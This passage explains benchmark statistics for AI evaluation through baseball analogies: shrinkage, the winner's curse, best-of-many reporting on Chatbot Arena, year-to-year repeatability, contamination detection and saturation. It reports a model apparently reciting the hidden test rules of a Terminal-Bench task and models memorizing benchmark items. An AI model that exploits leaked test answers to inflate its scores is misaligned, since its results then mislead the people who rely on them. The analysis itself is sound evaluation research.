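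Shrinkage brings scores closer together, but it can change their order only when sample sizes differ. Efron and Morris also studied the rate of toxoplasmosis, an infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest observed rate was 29% above what its residents' ages predicted, but with a standard error of 30 points. After shrinkage, it was only 3.5% above and ranked twelfth. On a benchmark where c is 60 and the group mean is 60%, a model that gets 80% on 30 questions would drop to 66.7%. A model that gets 75% on 300 questions would drop only to 72.5% and rank higher.

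### A test on a full season

A test on eighteen players is small. Brown (2008), in *In-Season Prediction of Batting Averages*, estimated the ability of 567 players from the first three months of the 2005 season, then checked the estimates against the rest of the season for the 499 who batted enough. He subtracted the error that luck in the rest of the season would cause even for a perfect forecast, and reported the remainder as a share of the error from using each player's raw average.

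| Method | All batters | Non-pitchers only | Pitchers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw average | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Group mean for everyone | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Empirical Bayes, maximum likelihood | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Empirical Bayes, method of moments | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| James-Stein | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Empirical Bayes, no assumed curve | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.21 |

Even after three months, a player's own batting average was a worse forecast than the league average. The best shrinkage method had roughly half the error of the player's own average. But two versions of empirical Bayes that differ only in how they estimate the mean and spread of talent had 0.59 and 0.90 times that error. The formula assumes that a player's number of at-bats is unrelated to ability, but good hitters bat more often. The maximum-likelihood version gives those hitters more weight, and since they are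 close together in ability, it underestimates the spread of talent and shrinks the forecasts too much.

The choice of group had a larger effect. Pitchers, whom teams pick for their pitching, batted .153 in the first half of 2005 and everyone else batted .255, so a single average of .240 describes neither group. If an analyst predicts that each player will bat his own group's average, the remaining error must be between 13% and 38% of the raw method's. The most sophisticated method in the table, applied to all players together, left 51%. It did well for a single formula because it estimates the shape of the talent distribution from the data. This partly separated the weakest hitters from the rest, so the method didn't pull them strongly toward the league average.

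Among non-pitchers, the shrinkage methods perform too similarly to rank. Brown's simulations suggest that their order could change from season to season, though the raw average would stay last. The raw average improves with more data. After one month, the league mean had only a quarter of the raw average's error, but after five months their errors were nearly equal for non-pitchers, and James-Stein still beat both.

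### Why the winner's score is too high

The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. On the invented benchmark, that is 60 + 1.87 × 8, or about 75%. The winning score of 75% is therefore what we should expect for the highest of 20 such models' scores, and we expect luck to account for 5.6 points of its 15-point lead over the mean.

This happens even when no one cheats. Before the test, each model is as likely to score above its true score as below it. But the winner is the model with the highest sum of ability and luck, so lucky models are more likely to win. If the best model is unlucky, another takes first place, usually with some good luck. The highest of the 20 true scores should be about 72%, but the winner's expected true score is only 69.4% because the winner is often not the best model. If all 20 models had a true score of exactly 60%,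 the highest observed score would still be about 69%.

Economists know this effect from auctions as the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen et al., 2026) measured it on 14 AI benchmarks by repeatedly drawing a smaller test from the real one. For SWE-bench Verified, the method draws 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and ranks all 173 systems on them. It then subtracts the winner's score on all 500 tasks from its score on the draw. The average difference across 5,000 draws, scaled down because smaller tests are noisier, estimates the bias in the real winning score. Using 500 tasks per draw would work less well because it would treat every gap on the real leaderboard as a true difference, including gaps caused by luck. Smaller draws add enough noise to outweigh those gaps.

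The correction lowered the scores of the two systems tied for first on SWE-bench Verified from 79.2% to 78.3%. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those improvements were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction ranged from 0.09 points on a test with 988 tasks to 3.86 points on one with 50. To check their method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark in half, chose the winner on one half and scored it again on the other. The winner's average error was 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after.

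They also compared their method with empirical Bayes in a simulation of SWE-bench Verified in which they knew the true scores. The winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average. Their correction reduced this error to 0.21 points, while empirical Bayes reduced it only to 1.10. One likely reason is that empirical Bayes used all 173 systems to estimate the spread of ability. Many of them are far below the leaders, so the spread is wide and the formula treats the winner's lead as mostly real.

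The ten close rivals and ten old models from the section on reliability show how large this problem can be. The rivals average 80%, and the best of them should score about 87% on 100 questions. Shrinking that score toward the rivals' mean, with a reliability of .20, gives an estimate of 81%. Adding the ten old models, which average 40%, lowers the group mean to 60% but raises reliability to .95, and the estimate becomes 86%. The estimate rises despite the lower mean because higher reliability gives the observed score much more weight.

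### The best of several tries

A developer can also create a winner's curse alone, by running one model several times and publishing the best result. For a model with a true score of 60% on the invented benchmark, one run has a standard error of 3.2 points when the questions stay the same and 4.9 points when each run has new questions. The expected gain from luck alone is:

| Number of tries | Same questions each time | New questions each time |
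|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.8 points | 2.8 points |
| 5 | 3.7 points | 5.7 points |
| 10 | 4.9 points | 7.5 points |
| 20 | 5.9 points | 9.1 points |

More often, the tries differ, as when a developer tests ten prompts, or ten checkpoints from one training run, and keeps the best. Suppose the true scores of ten prompts on these questions have a standard deviation of 2 points, and each prompt gets one run. The observed scores then have a variance of 14, with 4 from real differences and 10 from chance. The best prompt will score about 5.8 points above the average of the ten, but only 4/14 of that, or 1.6 points, is real. Choosing that prompt is sensible, since it is probably better than average, but reporting the score that led to the choice overstates the benefit by 4.1 points.

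The shrinkage formula needs no further adjustment for the number of tries, as long as its mean and spread describe all of them. If the developer publishes only the best of ten scores, outsiders can't estimate the mean or the spread, so they can't discount that score correctly.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into scores, allowing for the strength of each opponent. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had tested many versions privately and published only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard before it released Llama 4, and Google had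 10 in early 2025. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports a test of this effect in which two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The paper also simulates the gain from private testing but is inconsistent about its size, giving about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

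In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the size of the simulated gain depends on how much the versions vary, an amount the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. In LMArena's own analysis, testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes raises the best score by about 11 points, and the bias disappears as new votes come in. LMArena added that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped, so the difference between them was ordinary noise. It argued that any large gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one.

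The operators are right about the noise, but choosing the version with the highest score favors versions that noise has pushed up. The intervals for the identical copies were about 21 points on either side, which implies a standard error of about 11. With that standard error, the best of 27 identical copies would gain about 22 points by luck. LMArena's figure of 11 points for 50 versions corresponds to a standard error of about 5, which requires more votes. Luck could therefore have moved a model past several rivals when votes were few, but it would hardly explain a gain of 100 points.

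New votes reduce the bias gradually. If a version gained 11 points from luck in its first 3,000 votes, adding 2,000 new votes to the old ones still leaves 6.6 of those points. Scoring the published model on new votes alone would remove the bias at once. Singh and colleagues wanted the leaderboard to publish every result and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. LMArena instead promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still allows several private versions. Under this policy, Arena marks the score of any model first tested anonymously as preliminary until "enough fresh votes" arrive after its release.

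### Shrinkage in AI evaluation

Shrinkage is most useful when there are many small groups to measure. A benchmark may have thousands of questions but only ten on a particular medical specialty or sport, and a model's score on those ten is very noisy. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) was an early use of empirical Bayes for this problem, and estimated the accuracy of four small language models on each topic within a benchmark.

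They compared three methods. The direct method uses the model's score on the topic's own questions. The regression method ignores that score and predicts it from other information, such as which model it is, how confident the model was in its answers, and the wording of the topic. The empirical Bayes method averages the two:

estimate = (A × direct score + s² × prediction) / (A + s²)

Here s² is the chance variance of the direct score, and A is the variance of the true scores around the predictions. This is the shrinkage formula with a separate prediction for each topic instead of a single group mean. To stop chance error in a topic's direct score from influencing its prediction, they split the data into two halves and fitted the regression on one half to make predictions for the other.

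Fogliato and colleagues drew small samples from large datasets 1,000 times and treated the full datasets as the truth. On average, the empirical Bayes estimates had 30% less squared error than the direct scores and 20% less than the regression. Their confidence intervals were about 20% narrower than those of the direct method, though some contained the truth less often than the intended 95%. Shrinkage helped little when the groups were large, and on one collection of text-generation tasks it raised the squared error from 0.0010 to 0.0016. The identity of the model and its confidence in its answers improved the predictions most, while the wording of the topic added little. The predictions were therefore mostly one average per model, similar to the separate averages for each type of player in Brown's study.

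Researchers have since moved toward hierarchical Bayesian models, which estimate groups and their members together. Statisticians call the resulting shrinkage partial pooling, because each group's estimate draws partly on the others. *DEPART* (2026) uses such a model to separate the effects of model, benchmark and language on multilingual scores, because many language-benchmark combinations have only one result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory, compared separate estimates for five tasks with partly pooled ones. The researchers chose a pooled model after testing how well each version predicted held-out results.

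General tools are also appearing. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) compares its own method against HiBayES, a July 2025 framework that pools results across related areas. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) offers simple formulas for repeated attempts at the same problems, and testers can include earlier evidence in the prior. The approach is not yet standard. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a software package for small evaluations, notes advantages of Bayesian methods but uses conventional ones and leaves a Bayesian version to future work.

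### Which mean?

Baseball fans found shrinkage hard to accept for star players. When the analyst TangoTiger defended it in *Tango's 11 points to think about* (2004), a reader quoted an earlier objection from someone who saw no reason why regular players' "true talent is dependent upon the performance of others". Barry Bonds had been the best hitter in the game for years, and the method would always pull his estimate down.

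Other players' results do not affect Bonds's talent, but they show how rare such talent is, and so how likely a very high figure is to include some luck. TangoTiger also noted that the correction is small for an established player. After 1,800 plate appearances, it removes only 10% of his lead over the average, so a hitter who was 50 runs a year better than average would be estimated at 45. The objector accepted that the method works for a group but still thought it meaningless for one player. For a single player, the estimate is a statement of probability. Bonds's true talent may be higher than his record, but it is more likely to be lower.

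Another analyst in the discussion raised the harder problem of which group to compare a player with. A big left-handed power hitter arguably belongs with others of his type, whose average is higher. But a narrower group has fewer members, so its mean and spread are harder to estimate, and someone has to decide which traits define it. Another reader doubted the bell curve because professional teams drop weak players, which leaves the major leagues with many ordinary hitters, a few great ones, and nobody as far below average as the stars are above it. A symmetrical curve may therefore pull estimates for the best players down too far.

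These problems are worse for AI models. The league batting average changes little from one season to the next, so last year's players are a reasonable guide to this year's. The Hardball Times points out that if players' talent changed at random without drifting back toward the average, the gap between the best and worst would widen every year, which doesn't happen. But developers build new models to be better than the old ones, and the average rises with each generation, so a new frontier model is not a random draw from the models already on the leaderboard. If one scored 85% on the invented benchmark, shrinking its score toward the old average of 60% would give 75.6% and could hide real progress.

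One reply is to predict the mean from the model's release date, the computing power used to train it, or the results of earlier models from the same company. Suppose the trend over time predicts 70% for a model released today, and true scores vary around the trend with a standard deviation of 4 points. The variance is 16 squared points, so c is 0.24 / 0.0016, or 150. The estimates compare as follows:

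| Observed score | Shrunk toward the old average of 60% (c = 60) | Shrunk toward the trend of 70% (c = 150) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60.0% | 66.0% |
| 75% | 69.4% | 72.0% |
| 85% | 75.6% | 76.0% |

Shrinking toward the trend gives a fairer estimate for the model with 75%, but it hardly helps the one with 85%. The target is better, but the method also assumes that true scores vary less around it, so the test result gets less weight. Anyone who expects occasional breakthroughs should allow for more variation around the trend, at least on the upper side. The cap that Efron and Morris used for Clemente would leave the estimate for the 85% model at about 82%. More questions also help. A score of 85% on 1,000 questions shrinks only to 83%, even with little variation allowed around the trend.

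The first row shows another drawback. A disappointing new model that scored 60% gets an estimate of 66% because it is new. Similarly, if the mean depends on the company, two models with identical answers can get different estimates because one comes from a more successful laboratory. If that laboratory published only the best of many private versions, the average of its earlier scores is too high, and shrinkage carries that bias into the next model's estimate. Many developers also keep their training compute secret, so an analyst would have to estimate it.

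Results on other benchmarks can also provide a prior. If a model has done well on five other coding tests, its prior estimate for a sixth should probably be higher than one based only on its release date. This works best if the tests measure the same ability. If a model is unusually good at the sixth task, its ordinary results on the others would pull its estimate down. If answers to all six tests have leaked into its training data, the prior and the new score will both be too high, and the prior will seem to confirm the score.

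A buyer may accept these drawbacks for a better forecast, but they would be hard to defend when deciding who won a competition. A leaderboard that publishes shrunken scores should therefore show the raw scores beside them and state which mean and which c it used. A reader who thinks the new model belongs in a different group can then redo the calculation.

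## Whether a score repeats on a fresh test

Shrinkage predicts that the winner of the invented benchmark, with 75%, would average 69.4% on fresh questions. Giving the models a new test would check this prediction. In baseball, each season serves as a new test, and analysts usually measure how well a statistic repeats by correlating players' figures in one season with the same players' figures in the next. A low year-to-year correlation may mean that the statistic is mostly luck, or that the players, their teams or their ballparks changed. An AI model with fixed weights doesn't change, but it may have memorized the answers to its original test, a problem that baseball doesn't have.

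### What a year-to-year correlation mixes together

If both seasons give equally reliable figures, the correlation is a product:

year-to-year correlation = reliability of one season × correlation between the true scores of the two seasons

A small sample lowers the reliability, and the correlation between true scores falls below 1 if some players improve or decline, or if their circumstances change.

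Baseball Prospectus found a year-to-year correlation of .85 in strikeout rate for batters with at least 300 plate appearances in consecutive seasons from 2003 to 2008. If these batters averaged 500 plate appearances, a regression constant of 53 gives a reliability of .90. Dividing .85 by .90 gives a true-score correlation of .94, so most of the shortfall from 1 was luck, and the order of batters' real strikeout rates hardly changed from one year to the next.

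The formula doesn't separate changes in a player from changes in his circumstances. Pitcher List, a baseball site, estimates that fielding accounted for about 54 of the hits the Los Angeles Angels allowed in 2025. A pitcher who left the Angels for a team with better fielders would probably allow fewer hits without pitching any better. Analysts try to correct for this by comparing each pitcher with his teammates, who have the same fielders and home ballpark.

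### McCracken and hits on balls in play

The most famous use of year-to-year correlation is in Voros McCracken's *Pitching and Defense* (Baseball Prospectus, 2001). McCracken separated the results that fielders can't affect, such as strikeouts, walks and most home runs, from those they can. He then calculated the share of balls in play against each pitcher that became hits.

Pitchers with many strikeouts one year tended to have many the next, but their rates of hits on balls in play were hardly related from year to year. Greg Maddux had one of the best rates in baseball in 1998, one of the worst in 1999 and one of the better ones in 2000. The rate of a pitcher's teammates predicted his rate the next season better than his own did. McCracken also compared pitchers who were alike in everything except the number of hits they had allowed. The following year, the rate was .292 for the high-hit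 group and .291 for the low-hit group. He concluded that there was "little if any difference among major-league pitchers" in preventing hits on balls in play.

McCracken's article gave no correlation coefficients. Tippett's *Can pitchers prevent hits on balls in play?* (2003) calculated them from 7,486 pairs of consecutive seasons since 1913 in which a pitcher faced at least 400 batters each year. Others have repeated the calculation, including FanGraphs' *How Much Control Do Pitchers Exert Over Exit Velocity?* for 93 pitchers and RotoWire's *The Z Files* for recent seasons.

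| Seasons | Source | Strikeout rate | Hits on balls in play | Hits on balls in play, relative to team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1913–2002 | Tippett | .73 | .16 | .09 |
| 2003–2008 | Baseball Prospectus | .77 | .22 | .15 |
| 2015–2016 | FanGraphs | – | .24 | – |
| 2021–2022 | RotoWire | .70 | .09 | – |
| 2022–2023 | RotoWire | .69 | .05 | – |

The correlations support McCracken's observation, but Tippett disputed the conclusion. Small differences add up over a career. Charlie Hough, who threw a slow, erratic knuckleball, allowed 299 fewer hits on 11,586 balls in play than his teammates' rates would predict. Chance alone would keep that difference within 93 hits in either direction 95% of the time. Among 351 pitchers with at least 6,000 balls in play, more than 12% had career results that chance would produce less than 1% of the time.

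Both findings can be true because a season is too short to show the skill. In the comments under the 2003–2008 study, its author calculated that luck alone produces a standard deviation of .0193 over a typical season of 560 balls in play, while the observed figure, relative to the team, was .0202. That leaves only about .006 for real differences between pitchers, so the correlation would be around .09 even if no pitcher's skill ever changed. If we instead take the observed .15 as the reliability of a season, c is about 3,200 balls in play, or nearly six seasons. At Hough's 11,586, reliability is .78.

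Real differences are also small because teams have already dismissed the pitchers who are easy to hit. Baseball Prospectus found that minor-league pitchers who later reached the major leagues were typically 10% to 15% better in strikeouts, walks and home runs than those who never did, and about 3% better on balls in play. Part of that 3% must be luck, since teams promote pitchers who have recently allowed few runs. Tippett's finding that pitchers with short careers did worse on balls in play has the same weakness, because an unlucky pitcher may lose his job.

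McCracken soon accepted that pitchers differ slightly, in a way he called "statistically significant if generally not very relevant". Piette, Braunstein and colleagues (2010), in *A Point-Mass Mixture Random Effects Model for Pitching Metrics*, estimated that about 80% of starting pitchers truly differ from the league average on balls in play, but their model often couldn't identify which ones. They also warned against relying on year-to-year correlations alone. McCracken's advice still works well for forecasting. In the FanGraphs data, guessing .300 for every pitcher missed the next season's figure by .019 on average, compared with .025 when using each pitcher's own previous figure. So a low year-to-year correlation shows that last year's figure is a poor guide to next year's, but it doesn't rule out real differences in skill.

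### What is a season for a model?

A new season changes a player's opponents, age and often teammates all at once. When testing a model, testers can change one thing at a time, and at least four comparisons could count as the equivalent of a new season.

| Next "season" | What changes | What could reorder the models, apart from chance |
|---|---|---|
| A parallel form of the benchmark | The items | Leaked answers to the old items, or training toward them |
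| A later yearly edition | The items, and perhaps their difficulty and style | The same, plus new material that suits some models better |
| The same items through a changed service | The harness, settings or computers | Test conditions, or an unannounced change to the model |
| The next model in the family | The model | Real change in ability, or more training toward the test |

A parallel form, which is a second set of items written to the same plan, is the cleanest test of whether a score repeats because only the items change. A yearly contest comes close, but its exams are written for human contestants and may differ in difficulty and mix of topics from year to year.

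Running the same items again through a changed service can expose faults in the testing, though it doesn't show how models would do on new questions. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its own results with those of HELM, a public testing project, on 14 benchmarks. On four of them, three models that both had tested ranked differently. The models' outputs showed that the scores depended on whether a model followed the required answer format. Three models are very few, but new items can't explain the change because the questions were the same. In *MathArena*, a project that tests models on new mathematics contests, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) report that some companies that host models seem to limit answer length. When a model's answers often stop short, the team may run it again through a different host.

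Successive models in a family are different systems, even when their names are similar. DeepSeek-R1 scored 70.0% on the 2025 AIME, an American school math contest, and its May 2025 update scored 89.2%. On HMMT, a harder contest run by students at Harvard and MIT, the update raised the score from 41.7% to 76.7%. Baseball players don't improve that much in a few months. Both contests took place in February 2025, before the update came out, so leaked answers could account for some of the gain. A correlation between the scores of one generation and the next therefore measures how consistent the developers are, and it can't show whether either generation's scores would repeat on a fresh test.

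### How much reshuffling to expect

Suppose the makers of the invented benchmark write a second edition of 100 questions to the same plan and test the same 20 models. The models haven't changed, so their true scores on the two editions correlate at 1. Their observed scores should correlate at .625, the reliability of one edition.

If ability and error follow bell curves, the share of pairs of models that change order on a fresh test is 1/2 − arcsin(.625)/π, or 28%. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so about 54 of them would swap. The change in a single model's score has a standard deviation of √(24 + 24), or 6.9 points, so a fall of 10 points would not be unusual. Among the ten close rivals, whose reliability is only .20, 44% of pairs would swap. A commentator who sees the new ranking might conclude that the old benchmark had leaked or that some models had got worse, even though the changes came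 only from measurement error.

The correlation also varies by chance. With 20 models and an expected value of .625, it should fall between about .25 and .84 in 95% of cases. In an earlier example, some editions suited particular models better than others, which lowered the expected correlation to .47. The formula gives this value as a reliability of .625 times a true-score correlation of .75. Reliably distinguishing .47 from .625 would take about 160 models, more than most leaderboards have.

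### Harder questions, leaked answers or luck

Most fresh tests produce lower scores, and the size of the drop doesn't reveal the cause. If the new questions are harder, every model should do worse. If some models had seen the old answers, those models should fall further than the rest. A control model helps to separate the two, provided it could not have seen either edition. For example:

| | Old edition | New edition | Change |
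|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, trained after the old edition appeared | 78% | 62% | −16 points |
| Control, trained before either edition appeared | 66% | 60% | −6 points |

The control's 6-point drop is an estimate of how much harder the new questions are. Model A dropped 10 points more than the control, which might be because of leaked answers. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences.

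But chance could also explain the 10 points. On one edition of 100 questions, the paired difference between two typical models has a standard error of about 4.9 points. The two editions have different questions, so the variances add, and the standard error of the 10 points is 6.9. The 95% interval runs from −3.6 to 23.6. To detect a 10-point effect 80% of the time, each edition would need about 380 questions.

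Regression to the mean can also look like contamination. People usually suspect the model that came first, but the winner of the invented benchmark would be expected to lose 5.6 points on a fresh edition through luck alone. An investigator should subtract that expected fall before blaming contamination, or choose which models to check by their training dates instead of their scores.

The method also fails if all the models have seen the old answers, because their scores then all drop on the new test, as they would if the new questions were harder. Balunovic and colleagues instead used the results of human contestants to adjust for difficulty, assuming that a contestant at a given rank is about equally good each year. The adjustment is imperfect, since a problem that is hard for teenagers may not be hard for a model.

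A popular shortcut for detecting leakage is to compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tested this on forecasting questions, where leakage means that the model's training data included the outcome. They used only questions resolved after the cutoffs of five leading models, so no model could have seen an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, which people usually take as a sign of leakage. A model legitimately has more information about events close to its cutoff, and Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate this effect from leakage.

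They recommend either looking for a sudden jump exactly at the cutoff or using a matched control model from the same family with an earlier cutoff. The control can be weaker overall, but without leaked answers, both models' performance must change in the same way over time. Their methods detected leakage in models they had deliberately trained on leaked answers and found none in clean copies. Tests of mathematics or coding have less of this problem, since algebra doesn't go out of date, but the new questions must still be harder for both models to the same degree. That is doubtful when one model scores near 100% and the other near 50%.

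### What fresh tests have found

In a classic 2019 replication, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a benchmark of recognizing objects in photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. Since all the models dropped, the likely cause was slightly harder pictures rather than training toward the old test. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues built a similar new test for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, with about a thousand new problems called GSM1k. Some families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, but the strongest models showed little sign of a drop.

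New mathematics contests each year let researchers check whether a model's score repeats. Balunovic and colleagues compared models on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME and HMMT. On AIME, many models did better on the older exam than human results predicted, often by 10% to 20%, and one early reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, did so by about 40%. The 2024 answers were online by the time developers trained most of these models. The discrepancy was much smaller on HMMT, which is less famous and so probably less common in training data. Harder problems in 2025 can't easily explain this pattern, because the comparison with human results accounts for difficulty.

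A new contest can include problems similar to ones already online. The same team searched the internet and found problems similar to 8 of the 30 on the 2025 AIME and to one on HMMT. Most of these were easy, and the team thinks they did not affect the overall results.

With a single model and no control, the evidence is much weaker. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026), one model solved 58.5% of AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, but only 36.7% of the 2025 problems, which appeared after its training cutoff. The paper attributes the drop to harder problems, because the model failed to finish its reasoning more often on the 2025 problems. The model still gave the right answer to 6.6% of the older problems it didn't finish, but to none of the unfinished 2025 problems, and the paper takes this difference as a trace of memorized answers.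 But only 19 of the 2025 problems were unfinished, and at a 6.6% success rate the model would get all 19 wrong 27% of the time by chance.

The 2025 exam is now old enough that newer models may have trained on it. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) looked for this in 90 models by predicting their AIME 2025 scores from their scores on MATH-500, an older set of problems. Models released after the exam did slightly better than predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .15), so a modest effect remains possible.

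For coding, *AlgoBench* (2026) sorted programming problems by year and tested models on both the originals and altered versions. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, solved 82.4% of the original problems from 2020 and 63.8% of those from 2024, a drop of 18.6 points. Its scores on the altered versions were 38.2 and 23.1 points lower, or 44.2% and 40.7%, a drop of only 3.5 points between the two years. Harder problems might explain a drop of that size, but the other 15 points or so lost on the originals seem to reflect the model's lower familiarity with the newer problems. The remaining gap of 23.1 points between the original and altered 2024 problems is harder to interpret, because the alterations may make a problem more difficult even for a model that never saw the original.

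### Training toward a test, and leaked answers

A developer can raise a score without using the test's own questions, for example by training a model on thousands of similar ones or tuning it to the expected answer format. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this "benchmaxxing" and reserves "benchleaking" for cases where the test questions themselves enter the training data. Both inflate the score, but a model trained on similar questions may also do well on a parallel form of the test. It would do worse only on questions in a different style or in real work.

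The paper tested two Chinese models on 89 coding tasks and on versions of those tasks with changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The paper suggests that the models may be overfitted to the original tasks. But the modified tasks may also be harder, because the two drops (13.3 and 15.8 points) are similar and the comparison includes no model known not to be overfitted.

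Its evidence from the models' reasoning doesn't depend on difficulty. Terminal-Bench, the benchmark of command-line tasks, checks solutions with hidden tests. One task asks for four-part harmony in the style of Bach without specifying each voice's range. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, which it could hardly have guessed. While solving tasks normally, it stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. An AI grader identified these cases, so some may be mistakes.

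Some models can recite almost an entire test. The same paper tested four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, by giving them a few solved examples and letting them keep writing. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, the programming benchmark, together with their official solutions, including a misspelling of "example". It averaged 85.2% over 20 benchmark scores, the best of the four. Counting every leaked item as wrong lowered its average to 68.6%, the worst of the four.

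That reversal shows how much had leaked but not how good the model is, because the adjustment removes credit for every leaked item, even one the model could have solved unaided. On GSM8K, for instance, 80.1% of the items had leaked and the adjusted score was 17.2%, so the model must have solved 86% of the remaining items (17.2 of 19.9 points), compared with 92% of the leaked ones. Either it is good at arithmetic or it had also learned the remaining items without reciting them word for word, and testing it on new problems could show which.

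Researchers can also look for signs that a model has memorized a benchmark without comparing its scores. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) applied a detector of this kind to benchmarks that publish a new edition every year. Across six models, the median contamination signal was 5 to 15 points lower for editions published after a model's training cutoff. This supports using new editions, but it doesn't measure how much contamination raised accuracy.

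### Saturation

Even a clean benchmark stops being useful for ranking when the best models solve nearly everything. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, defines saturation as the point where a benchmark can no longer reliably distinguish between leading models. If the benchmark was valid, saturation may also be good news, since it means the models can do the task.

As scores approach 100%, the gaps between models shrink faster than the random error in their scores. Suppose one model makes twice as many errors as another. If they score 60% and 80% on 100 questions, the gap is 20 points and the weaker model's standard error is 4.9 points. If they score 96% and 98%, the gap is 2 points and the standard error is 2.0. The gap is ten times smaller, but the standard error is only 2.5 times smaller. Scores therefore become less reliable and correlate less with scores on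 a fresh edition of the test, even though one model still makes twice as many errors as the other. Leaked answers also become harder to detect, because a model that can solve 97% of the questions without them gains at most 3 points from them.

The MathArena results show the effect of saturation. AIME and HMMT took place in the same month of 2025, so they are roughly parallel forms of a mathematics test. Balunovic and colleagues found a rank correlation above .80 between them across the tested models. The correlation works out to .63 among the 12 models in their main table and −.15 among the six with the highest averages. Six models are too few for a precise estimate, but their AIME scores had a standard deviation of only 2.4 points, while the choice of 30 problems alone can produce an error of about 5 points. Choosing among those six by AIME score was therefore mostly a matter of luck.

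Adding more easy questions to a saturated benchmark is an inefficient remedy. Harder questions spread the models out again.

### Renewing a test without losing the record

Fixed questions make scores comparable over time, but they leak and become too easy. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that careful human screening of SWE-bench's tasks could not control what happened after publication. New questions solve these problems, but their scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. If the best score was 80% last year and is 75% on this year's edition, the models may have improved while the test got harder.

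According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), models saturated MathArena's contests within a year, and the team still maintains only one of its original benchmarks, Project Euler. It replaced the others with newer contests, proofs and questions from research papers. It also made a very hard set, Apex, from 12 contest problems that no model it tested in August 2025 could solve.

Some problems were chosen this way partly because the tested models were unlucky on them, so those models should do a little better on a second attempt. A model released later wasn't used to choose the problems, so its score isn't lowered by that bad luck, and part of its lead over the older models on Apex may be regression to the mean.

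A compromise is to renew part of the test and run every model on both the old and new parts. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), which tests models on obscure programming languages, promises at least 40 new private problems every six months and a rerun of all listed models on the old and new problems together. It won't publish which private problems each model solved, in case developers train on this information. This prevents outsiders from making the paired comparisons that would show whether two models really differ.

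Rerunning every model is affordable when the answers are short. Balunovic and colleagues spent about $2,000 to test more than 50 models on 162 problems. Rerunning them on software tasks that take hours costs far more, and it becomes impossible once a developer withdraws an old model.

On the invented benchmark, the makers could replace 50 of the 100 questions each year. Comparing the same models' scores on both halves would show how much harder the new half is, the first step toward putting editions on a common scale. But a score on 50 questions has a standard error of 6.9 points, and the difference between one model's scores on the two halves has a standard error of 9.8. A leak would have to raise a single model's score on the old half by nearly 20 points to be clearly detectable. To catch smaller leaks, the makers would need several hundred questions in each half, and they would have to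 write that many new ones every year.

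## Item difficulty and a common scale for models

A percentage score gives the same credit for every question. This does little harm when all the models answer the same questions, but 60% on last year's edition of a test may show more ability than 65% on an easier edition this year. Baseball analysts have a similar problem with ballparks. In Denver, for example, the ball flies farther in the thin air and teams score more runs. If teams score 20% more in one ballpark than elsewhere, a batter who plays half his games there will have totals about 10% too high, so analysts divide them by 1.10. They make similar corrections for the pitchers he faced.

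Different models answer the same questions, so testers can also adjust for the difficulty of each question. Item response theory (IRT) estimates that difficulty and places it on the same scale as the models' ability.

### The one- and two-parameter formulas

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest version in 1960. Each test-taker has an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and the chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between them:

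P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

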